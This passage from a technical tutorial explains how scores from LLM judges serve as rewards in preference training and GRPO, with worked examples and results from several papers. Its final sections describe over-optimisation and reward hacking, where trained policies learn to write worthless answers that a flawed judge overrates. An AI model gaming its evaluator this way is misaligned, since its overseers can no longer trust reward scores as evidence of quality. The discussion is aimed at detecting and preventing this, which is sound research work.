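$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises the implicit reward and the second lowers it, and they balance when $\hat r_i=\log(Kw_i)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the targets are 0.58 for A, 0.08 for B and C, and −2.92 for D. These targets give the best policy exactly. The highest-scoring answer never has a negative target.

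However, NCA estimates $Z(x)$ from the same $K$ answers, so it assumes they are typical of the reference policy. If a much stronger model wrote all $K$, NCA would still lower the probability of the worst one, even if that answer was better than anything the policy could write.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using four scored answers per prompt:

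| Method | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 59.4% |

Both new methods beat ordinary DPO, but DPO with three pairs had a win rate similar to theirs. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on more of the answers rather than from keeping the gaps between scores. The MT-Bench results are better evidence that keeping the gaps helps, although the differences there are small.

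### Quantile rewards

We can also train on single answers, but this requires knowing $\beta\log Z(x)$, the constant that cancels in a pair. If we knew it, each answer's implicit reward would have a fixed target, $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$. This would avoid a weakness of training on pairs, where one answer must be rejected even if both are better than what the policy writes now.

Matrenok and colleagues start from the fact that $Z(x)$ depends only on how the reference policy's answers score. Answers with the same score all contribute the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so we can group the sum by score:

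$$Z(x)=\sum_r P_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta},$$

where $P_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)$ is the chance that an answer from the reference policy scores $r$. For our example this is $\tfrac14e^{9.5}+\tfrac12e^{9}+\tfrac14e^{6}$, the same 7,492 as before. Usually we don't know the distribution of scores, and it differs between prompts. But we can replace the scores with something whose distribution we do know.

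Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher:

$$r_q(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big).$$

An answer that scores at least as high as 90% of them gets 0.9. If ties are negligible, 10% of the reference policy's answers have a quantile reward below 0.1, 20% have one below 0.2, and so on. The quantile rewards are therefore uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the partition function is

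$$Z=\int_0^1e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770. The loss is the squared difference between the implicit reward and its target:

$$\big(r_q(x,y)-0.770-\hat r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Only answers above the 77th percentile have a positive target. The best answer should become 10 times as probable as under the reference policy, and a median answer should become about a fifteenth as probable. With $\beta=0.01$, the threshold rises to the 95.4th percentile, so training lowers the probability of about 95% of the reference policy's answers.

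The level of the judge's scores has no effect on the quantile rewards, although Matrenok and colleagues describe this as learning from an absolute reward. The rewards would stay the same if the judge lowered every score by 30 points, or if it stretched some parts of its scale and squeezed others. This is an advantage with LLM judges, whose points may not be evenly spaced. The drawback is that two answers of very different quality get almost the same reward if few of the reference policy's answers fall between them.

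### When scores tie

The formula for $Z$ fails if many answers have the same score. Our example isn't uniform either, since there are only four possible answers and two of them tie:

| Answer | Quantile reward | Target using 0.770 | Target using the exact constant | Probability under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 86% |
| B | 0.75 | −0.020 | −0.127 | 7% |
| C | 0.75 | −0.020 | −0.127 | 7% |
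| D | 0.25 | −0.520 | −0.627 | 0.05% |

The exact constant is 0.877. Using 0.770 would give A a target probability of 250%. Most of this error comes from having only four answers, since the constant would still be 0.870 if their scores were all different. The last column also shows that the quantiles change the goal, raising A's share from 45% to 86%.

With a saturated judge, ties alone can make the uniform formula wrong. Suppose the reference policy can write thousands of different answers to a prompt, but the judge gives 60% of them its top score. Those answers all have a quantile reward of 1, and the exact constant is 0.949, so each should become 1.7 times as probable. The uniform formula sets the target at 10 times their original probability, which is impossible for answers that already have 60% of the probability. If every answer gets the same score, the policy shouldn't change at all,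 but the uniform formula still raises the target for every answer.

For scores with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues give a separate method. The developer samples answers from the reference policy, counts how often each score occurs, and calculates

$$Z(x)\approx\sum_i\hat P(r_i)\,e^{F(r_i)/\beta},$$

where $\hat P(r_i)$ is the observed share of answers with score $r_i$ and $F(r_i)$ is the share with that score or lower. They suggest it for fewer than 10 possible scores and expect the uniform formula to be a decent approximation otherwise. For LLM judges, the share of answers on the most common score probably matters more than the number of possible scores. In the sample that Sood examined, one score covered 61% of the answers, and the uniform formula would do badly there even with 100 levels. Using the probability-weighted mean as the score would remove many of the ties.

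### How QRPO performed

The quantiles also have to be estimated, which Matrenok and colleagues did using 1 to 20 answers per prompt from the reference policy. With three answers, an estimate of a true quantile of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.17, which is large when the threshold is 0.77. More answers helped when the reference policy had written the training data, but one to three were enough when a stronger model had written it, probably because most of the training answers were better than the reference policy's.

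They trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones. The first four rows are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last is the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems:

| Model and task | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air chat data | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback chat data | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
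| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air chat data | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback chat data | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, programming | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every row, but never led by more than 3 points. REBEL, which keeps the gaps between scores, did worse than DPO in four of the five rows. The chat rewards came from an explicit reward model with almost no ties, so these results don't show how QRPO would do with a saturated LLM judge.

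For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, longer answers tended to have higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO, but not under REBEL or QRPO. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores keep its correction for length, while preference labels do not. QRPO may still have encouraged long answers on UltraFeedback, where its Llama model had a raw win rate of 65.6% but a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8%.

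Choosing $\beta$ involves a trade-off. In one preference dataset, the average quantile was 0.91 for preferred answers and 0.45 for rejected ones. At $\beta=0.1$, training made the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less, as expected from the threshold of 0.77. At 0.01 and below, both became less probable. The best chat results nevertheless came from a $\beta$ of 0.0003, where nearly every training answer has a negative target and any improvement depends on the policy generalising to better answers. Such runs improved quickly but later got much worse, so Matrenok and colleagues recommend several rounds at a larger $\beta$ for general training. New rounds also update the quantiles, which become less informative once the policy is far better than its reference.

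### Choosing which pairs to train on

A developer who trains on preference pairs can still use the scores to choose the pairs. The obvious rule is to keep pairs with a large score gap, because a small gap may be noise. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on image generators, with four scored images per prompt. Training on the pair with the largest gap was faster and gave a better final model than training on all six pairs, and training on the pair with the smallest gap did worst.

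*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) instead keeps the pairs with the smallest gap in implicit reward. The weight of a pair in DPO's update is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. This weight is 0.5 for a gap of 0 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little.

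The gaps came from a different model that had already been through DPO, which weakens this argument. The new policy starts as a copy of its own reference policy, so all its gaps are 0 and every pair begins with the same weight. The method works only if pairs that are hard for one model are also hard for another. Choosing pairs with models from three families gave similar results, which is some evidence for this.

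Across four datasets, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the selected 10% of pairs gave length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%. The selected pairs also beat the full data on three of the four datasets. On one of them, Skywork, even the random 10% beat the full data (19.6% against 18.1%), so having less data explains part of that gain. Selection can also remove important data. Explicit reward models trained on the selected Skywork pairs were 61% accurate on reasoning, compared with 84% for those trained on all the pairs.

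The two rules can choose opposite pairs. Suppose a partly trained policy has these gaps:

| Pair | Gap in rescaled score | Gap in implicit reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A over B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C over D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The score gap favours the pair "A over D", which the policy has mostly learned. The implicit reward gap favours the pair "A over B", where there is little to learn. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) subtract the second gap from the first, which favours the pair "C over D". The developer has to tune $\beta$ to put the two gaps in a common unit.

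They ignore the sign of each gap, which matters when the scores and the policy favour different answers. In one of their examples, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favoured the right answer by 5.5. The difference is 11.7 with signs, which makes the mislabelled pair look extremely valuable, but 0.7 without them, which is below the average of 1.3. Qi and colleagues keep the sign, so their method would rank such a pair near the top. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that a smaller gap means a higher DPO loss, and that a wrong label is one common reason for a high loss.

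Training on the 40% of pairs with the largest difference beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval for one model and 6.2 for another. These tests used SimPO's version of the implicit reward, the average log probability per token, because DPO's is 0 for every answer before training. In a later test with newly generated data, training a Llama model on 10,000 selected pairs beat training it on 10,000 ordinary ones by 8 points with SimPO, but by only 0.2 with DPO.

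With an LLM judge, it makes sense to score some answers twice to see how much the scores usually change between runs, then drop pairs of answers whose scores differ by no more than that. The implicit reward can then help choose among the remaining pairs.

### What each method keeps

None of these methods uses the level of the scores.

| Method | Keeps | Discards | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | Which answers scored highest and lowest | The gap and the answers in between | The highest-scoring answer really is better than the lowest |
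| DPO, all pairs | The order of the answers | Gaps and ties | Even small gaps are in the right direction |
| REBEL | The gap between two scores, including ties | Nothing except the level | Evenly spaced points and a $\beta$ that suits their unit |
| iREPO | How strongly annotators prefer the best answer to the worst | Scores, and the middle answers once the strengths are fitted | Several annotators, votes that aren't unanimous, and the Bradley-Terry model |
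| InfoNCA | The gaps among several scores | Nothing except the level | Evenly spaced points and suitable values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ |
| NCA | The gaps among several scores | Nothing except the level | The same as InfoNCA, and answers typical of the reference policy |
| QRPO | An answer's rank among the reference policy's answers | The gaps | Accurate quantiles, and few ties unless the developer estimates $Z(x)$ from the score counts |

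## Using judge scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the judge scores them, whereas training on answers scored in advance uses a fixed dataset. A judge whose scores separate the answers well at the start may therefore give nearly all the new answers top scores by the end.

### One round of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, the training program:

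1. samples a group of answers from the policy, often four or eight;
2. gets a judge score for each answer;
3. subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation;
4. updates the policy's weights, making answers with positive results more probable and answers with negative results less probable.

Step 3 gives each answer's advantage, which is simply its standardised score. For our four answers, the advantages are 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and −1.71.

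The update applies A's advantage to every token in A, so a vital step and a filler phrase get the same push. Clipping limits how far the push can go. In the standard objective, which Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out in *GRRM*, a paper on training a translation model, each token contributes

$$\min\big(w A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $w$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, making a token in A more than 20% more probable earns nothing extra.

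### What the division removes and what it amplifies

Because standardising removes the level and the unit of the scores, rescaling them to 0–1 beforehand changes nothing.

Normalization preserves uneven spacing between scores. If the judge gave 95, 65, 65 and 60, the order would be the same, but the advantages would be 1.71, −0.45, −0.45 and −0.81, so training would make B and C less probable instead of more.

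The division causes trouble when the scores are close. Suppose another group scores 96, 95, 95 and 95. The standard deviation is only 0.43, against 13.9 for our four answers, so each point counts 32 times as much as in the first group. The answer with 96 gets an advantage of 1.73, the largest possible in a group of four (for $G$ answers the limit is $\sqrt{G-1}$), and the others get −0.58. A led the first group by five points and got 0.81.

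A one-point lead may be noise. Suppose four answers are equally good, and the judge gives each a 95 with 90% probability and a 96 with 10% probability. The scores will differ in about 34% of such groups, and in 29% a single answer will score 96 and get the full advantage of 1.73 by luck.

Random scoring errors average out over many groups, though they make the updates more erratic. But if the judge consistently tends to give the longest answer an extra point, the effect accumulates, and training strongly pushes the policy towards longer answers on the prompts where the scores would otherwise be tied.

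The division also affects the KL penalty, because scaling up the rewards is equivalent to lowering $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 on standardised scores acts like 1.4 on the raw scores in the first group and 0.04 in the second. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the scores in groups whose scores differ least. Some developers train without the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so when training a model to answer questions about images.

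### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The argument for this is that dividing gives a group that scores 96, 95, 95 and 95 as much influence as one that scores 95, 90, 90 and 60. Without the division, the advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 in the first group, and 11.25, 6.25, 6.25 and −23.75 in the second.

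The same thing happens with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without. If four are correct, each correct answer gets 1.00 with the division and 0.50 without. The division thus gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right.

But without the division, the unit of the scores matters again. Yang and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO when training their reward model, and scaled the rewards for the translation model to between 0 and 0.1 to make training more stable. On that scale, A's advantage would be 0.011. Optimisers such as Adam largely adjust for the overall size of the updates, but the unit still changes the weight of the reward relative to other terms, such as a KL penalty.

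Dividing is also reasonable, because a judge might spread its maths scores over 60 points and its poetry scores over 10, even if the poems differ in quality as much as the maths answers do. Without the division, the poems would have little influence on training. Yang and colleagues' choice to leave it out is a precedent, but it isn't evidence that doing so gives a better policy.

A compromise is to add a constant to the standard deviation. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny one to prevent division by zero when all the scores tie. A larger constant would also reduce the effect of near-ties. With rescaled scores and a constant of 0.01 (one point out of 100), the answer with 96 gets 0.52 instead of 1.73, while A still gets 0.76. A sensible starting value is the typical difference between the judge's scores when it scores the same answer twice.

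### When most answers get top marks

If all four answers in a group score 100, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If a judge gives 64% of answers the top score, and the scores in a group are independent, 17% of groups of four will tie at the top. If the judge gives 90% of answers the top score, 66% of groups will. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the real figures are probably higher.

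Saturation does harm even when only some of the scores tie. If answers A, B, C and D score 100, 100, 100 and 60, their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid D but not to prefer A to B.

Yang and colleagues measured how often two judges gave translations the maximum score. The judges either scored each translation separately or saw the whole group and scored it together. The ranges cover seven test sets:

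| Judge | Top scores, one answer at a time | Top scores, whole group together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Scoring the group together also improved the ranking. Averaged over six test sets, accuracy on pairs rose from 56% to 70% for Gemini and from 52% to 68% for DeepSeek, compared with 40% for random scores. Part of this gain comes from fewer ties, since the measure counts a tie as an error unless the reference scores also tie.

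They then trained two 7-billion-parameter judges, one for each scoring method, and used each judge to train a translation model with groups of four. The table shows translation quality as scored out of 100 by a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b. The difficult texts contain idioms, slang and specialist terms.

| Reward during training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages | Difficult Chinese to English | Difficult English to Chinese |
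|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Judge, one answer at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| Explicit reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Judge, whole group together | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

The drop from 65.7 to 8.2 happened mostly because the policy had started answering in English when the prompt asked for another language, and the judge kept rewarding it. Saturation was not the main cause, since the explicit reward model, which has no top score to saturate at, allowed the same behaviour. Translation into English gives a fairer comparison because this mistake can't occur there. On that task, the group judge was ahead by only 0.8 points on ordinary texts and 3.1 on difficult ones.

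During training, the rewards from the one-at-a-time judge rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, while the group judge's rose more slowly and kept fluctuating. This fits the saturation explanation, but the curves aren't quite comparable, because a group judge's scores reflect how the answers compare with one another. Their average might not reach the maximum even if every answer becomes excellent.

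For the same reason, a group judge can give a high score to the best of four bad translations. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, but GRPO has the same problem with any judge because it subtracts the group's mean score. A more practical limitation is that their judge was trained on groups of at most four, so it may rank larger groups less accurately.

Harder prompts can also reduce saturation. Before training, Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept only those prompts where at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. In one dataset, this reduced 38,870 prompts to 9,551 and lowered the average initial reward from 0.82 to 0.42.

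### Why a constant score adds no ranking information

A saturated judge score is often only part of the reward, alongside a test of whether the answer works. In that case, the judge score provably does not change how answers rank within a group.

Suppose the total reward is $r_i=t_i+c$, where $t_i$ is the test result and $c$ is a judge score that is the same for every answer. Adding $c$ raises the group mean by $c$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so

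$$\frac{(t_i+c)-(\operatorname{mean}(t)+c)}{\operatorname{std}(t)}=\frac{t_i-\operatorname{mean}(t)}{\operatorname{std}(t)}.$$

The advantages are the same as without the judge. If the test results also tie, the advantages are all zero.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove this for a reward that multiplies the judge score by another quantity. In their method, TraceLift, a planner writes some reasoning, and a second model with fixed weights, the executor, uses it to write the final answer. Let $q_i$ be the executor's chance of success with reasoning $i$, and $q_0$ its chance with no reasoning. If the judge gives all the reasoning the same score $c$, the expected reward is

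$$\tfrac12 q_i+\tfrac12 c\,(q_i-q_0)=\tfrac12(1+c)\,q_i-\tfrac12 c\,q_0.$$

The last term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it. The positive factor $\tfrac12(1+c)$ is also the same for the whole group, so it can't change the order, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Only the ranking by $q_i$ remains, which the executor's results already provide.

In their experiment, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning. A planner trained with the judge's scores solved 51.5% of programming problems on average, compared with 52.3% for one trained on the executor's results alone. This is roughly what the proof predicts, and the small difference could be noise. Using a reward model trained to distinguish good reasoning from versions with deliberate errors, the planner solved 54.9%.

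A score that varies may still not be useful. When Han and colleagues added the trained model's score to the reward without multiplying it by how much the reasoning helped the executor, the result fell to 51.6%. Some reasoning probably scored well without helping the executor write a working program.

### Combining several criteria

Instead of asking for one overall score, a developer can give the judge a list of criteria and combine the results. In the simplest version, which Fu and colleagues use, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

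$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their weights are 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue and 1 for polish. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the first and last gets 4/6, or 0.67.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also allow negative weights for faults and divide by the total positive weight. If the answer also had a fault with weight −2, it would get 2/6, or 0.33. The reward can fall below zero, so anyone who needs a 0–1 range has to clip it.

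All answers to a prompt share the same criteria, so dividing by the total weight has no effect on standardised advantages. If the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, dividing by the total weight does matter, because a prompt with many criteria would have larger rewards than a prompt with few if the weights weren't normalised.

One wrong verdict can make training reinforce a worse answer over better ones. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the judge wrongly credits the third answer with meeting a criterion worth 0.2, its reward becomes 0.7. Its advantage then rises from −1 to 1.41, and the advantages of the two better answers fall from 1 to 0.

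In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) show that such mistakes are common in at least some settings. They took 1,000 medical answers that had received credit and removed the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. To address this, they give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, covers the required content and supports its claims, and use the lowest.

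### Partial credit and probabilities

For criteria that need judgement, Yu and colleagues also let the judge give half credit, so the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. This helps on hard prompts where no answer fully meets a criterion, because the judge can still score a near miss above a complete failure.

However, judges may agree less on the middle grade, "partly satisfied", than on the other two, both with one another and with human experts. If so, a developer can drop it by counting a partly met requirement as unmet and a partly present fault as present. This makes the reward stricter and less noisy but creates more ties. Checking agreement first is worthwhile, particularly if the rubric has only two or three criteria.

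Another way to give partial credit is to use the judge's probability of "yes". Lv and colleagues treat each criterion score as the probability that the answer meets the criterion. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead samples a true-or-false verdict and gives all or none of the criterion's weight.

Using the judge's probability as the reward gives the same average as sampling a yes-or-no verdict, but sampling adds noise. Suppose the judge gives two equally good answers a 60% chance of meeting a criterion that carries half the total weight. Using the probability adds 0.3 to both rewards. Sampling a verdict for each answer adds either 0.5 or 0, and the two amounts differ 48% of the time. Probabilities are better if they are available, although a judge's probabilities can be badly calibrated.

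Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another one. Credit for using evidence, for example, shouldn't count for much if the facts are wrong. Lv and colleagues handle this by reducing the dependent criterion's probability:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_j\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's probability for criterion $i$, $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted probability for each criterion $j$ it depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence but only 0.2 for factual accuracy, which the evidence criterion depends on. With $\lambda=0.2$, the evidence criterion counts as $0.9\times(0.2+0.8\times0.2)$, or 0.32. A plain weighted sum would count it as 0.9, and a hard rule would count it as 0.

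In tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks after training with plain sums, 64.0 with hard rules and 72.6 with the gradual reduction. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern (66.6, 64.1 and 73.9). Hard rules probably do worse because one wrong verdict can remove all the credit that depends on it.

### Standardising each criterion first

Adding up the scores for each criterion before standardising can hide how much better an answer is. Suppose a group has two answers and the reward is the sum of two yes-or-no criteria. The advantages are 1 and −1 whether the first answer wins on both criteria or wins on one and ties on the other.

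GDPO standardises the scores for each criterion within the group, then takes their weighted sum. In the example, winning on one criterion now gives totals of 1 and −1, while winning on both gives 2 and −2. A last step standardises the totals over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the second group's advantages twice as large as the first's. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a judge with four separate rewards.

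This can also amplify noise in a single criterion. Suppose four answers get 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 for style, with equal weights:

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 2.73 |
| Second | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0 | 0.95 | −1.00 | −1.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.95 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

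In the last column, the gap between the two correct answers is larger than the gap between the second answer, which is correct, and the third, which is wrong. A difference of a hundredth of a point in style now counts for more than correctness. Adding a constant to each criterion's standard deviation, or ignoring differences smaller than the judge's noise, would prevent this.

If answers tie exactly on a criterion, that criterion contributes nothing. Qian and colleagues found that their reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps, while their other rewards kept improving. They therefore raise the weight of rewards below a target and lower the weight of those above it. This makes sense when a low reward means the policy has more to learn, but if the judge is too harsh on one criterion, the reweighting gives the harsh verdicts more influence.

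### When every answer fails an essential criterion

Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within the group so that small differences count for more. For example, when an automatic check measures how closely a transcription matches the correct text, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9.

The range to which a group's scores are stretched should depend on a threshold. If every answer is below it, the scores stretch to 0–0.5. If every answer is above it, they stretch to 0.5–1, and a mixed group uses the full 0–1 range. For example, if four answers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on an essential criterion and the threshold is 0.5, they all fail and get 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Stretching their scores to 0–1 would give the best of them full credit even though it failed.

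Another rule sets an answer's whole reward to zero if the stretched score for any essential criterion is below 0.5, or if two or more of these scores are at least 0.5 but below 1. This prevents good performance on optional criteria from making up for a serious failure.

These rules can still reward a failed answer when every answer in the group fails. If the rubric has only that criterion, the best answer keeps a reward of 0.5 and the other three get 0. GRPO then standardises the rewards, which gives the best failed answer an advantage of 1.73. Checking the essential criterion before stretching would be safer, because all four answers would get 0 and the group would have no effect on the policy. But the policy then couldn't learn from small improvements on its hardest prompts.

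The second rule can also be too harsh on good answers. If all the answers pass two essential criteria with slightly different scores, an answer that scores below the group's best on both loses its whole reward. Applying the rule to the original scores wouldn't fix this if a near-perfect 0.95 still counted as partial, so such scores need their own pass mark.

Yu and colleagues' complete method beat training on final-answer checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The comparison covers all their changes together, so it doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

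### What to log and what to change

Some of these problems are visible before training starts, and the rest show up in the logs if the developer keeps the original scores.

1. Before training, sample four to eight answers to each of about 100 prompts and score every answer twice. The standard deviation of the differences between the two runs, divided by $\sqrt2$, estimates the judge's noise.
2. Compare this with the standard deviation within groups. If the noise is 2 points, it makes up about 2% of the variance in a group with a standard deviation of 14, but 64% in a group with a standard deviation of 2.5.
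3. During training, log every original score, each group's standard deviation, the share of answers with the top score and the share of groups in which all scores tie. Log the same figures for each criterion.
4. Log answer length, language and failures to read a score. Besides penalising that answer, a failure recorded as 0 shrinks the differences between the others' advantages.
5. Use the same judge version and prompt for every answer in a group. A change between groups does little harm if it only shifts the scores, but a change within a group looks like a difference in quality.
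6. At regular intervals, get independent labels for answers to a fixed set of prompts. A rising reward can also mean that the policy is exploiting the judge.

| Symptom | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The share of top scores rises and many groups tie | Saturation | Use harder prompts, define the top score more strictly, take the probability-weighted mean or score the group together |
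| Scores differ within groups, but by no more than they do between repeat runs | Noise | Average several scores, add a larger constant to the standard deviation or skip groups with very small differences |
| Scores cluster on two or three numbers, such as 60 and 90, with little between them | A badly chosen scale | Describe more levels in the prompt, try another range or score separate criteria |
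| The size of the updates changes sharply when the range changes | No division by the standard deviation, and a reward unit that doesn't suit the other settings | Rescale all rewards to one range, then adjust $\beta$ and the learning rate |
| One criterion determines most advantages although its scores hardly differ | Standardising that criterion has amplified its noise | Add a constant to its standard deviation or add the criteria before standardising |
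| Every answer fails an essential criterion, but one still gets a large advantage | Standardising has hidden the failure | Check essential criteria on the original scores and skip the group if all the answers fail |

It is best to change one setting at a time and to repeat the noise check after any change to the judge or its prompt. If the scores of the policy's different answers to a prompt vary no more than the judge's repeat scores of the same answer, further training on those prompts mostly fits noise.

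## Checking a model that was trained against a judge

If a policy's average judge score rises from 60 to 95 during training, its answers may have improved, or it may have learned to write answers that the judge overrates. Often both happen, and they can't be distinguished from the score alone. Quality measured by an independent standard rises with the judge score for a while, then stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this pattern, called over-optimisation, for learned reward models in 2023, and it happens with LLM judges too.

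### Why an accurate judge can fail

Testing a judge before training shows how well it scores the answers the policy writes at that point. Training then changes the answers and favours whichever ones the judge scores too highly.

Suppose a judge gives nearly all answers to a prompt a rescaled score of 0.60, which is what they deserve, but gives 1.00 to one worthless kind of answer. The reference policy writes that kind once in 10,000 answers, so a test on 1,000 answers would probably not include any. Here is what the best policy does at different values of $\beta$:

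| Policy | Share of worthless answers | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Best policy, $\beta$ = 0.02 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The judge correctly scores 99.99% of the reference policy's answers but almost none of the final policy's answers. In real training, the other answers also differ in quality, so the policy usually improves before it gets worse.

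A flaw in the judge does harm only if the policy comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting policy writes a worthless pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one the policy writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in each of those 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest product of these two rates.

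A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. They never exploited a judge on easy problems. On hard ones, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns by fine-tuning the starting policy, which otherwise hardly ever wrote them. The runs therefore show which flaw a policy comes to exploit, but give little evidence of how often a policy would find one by itself.

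### Training judges with and without reasoning

Over-optimisation can be detected only by using a standard other than the reward itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold-standard judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge's probability-weighted mean score then served as the reward for training policies with GRPO.

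Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. The gold-standard judge's scores for the same policies rose, peaked and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but no size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters prevented it. A KL penalty at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it either.

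With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training scores also approached the maximum, but the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

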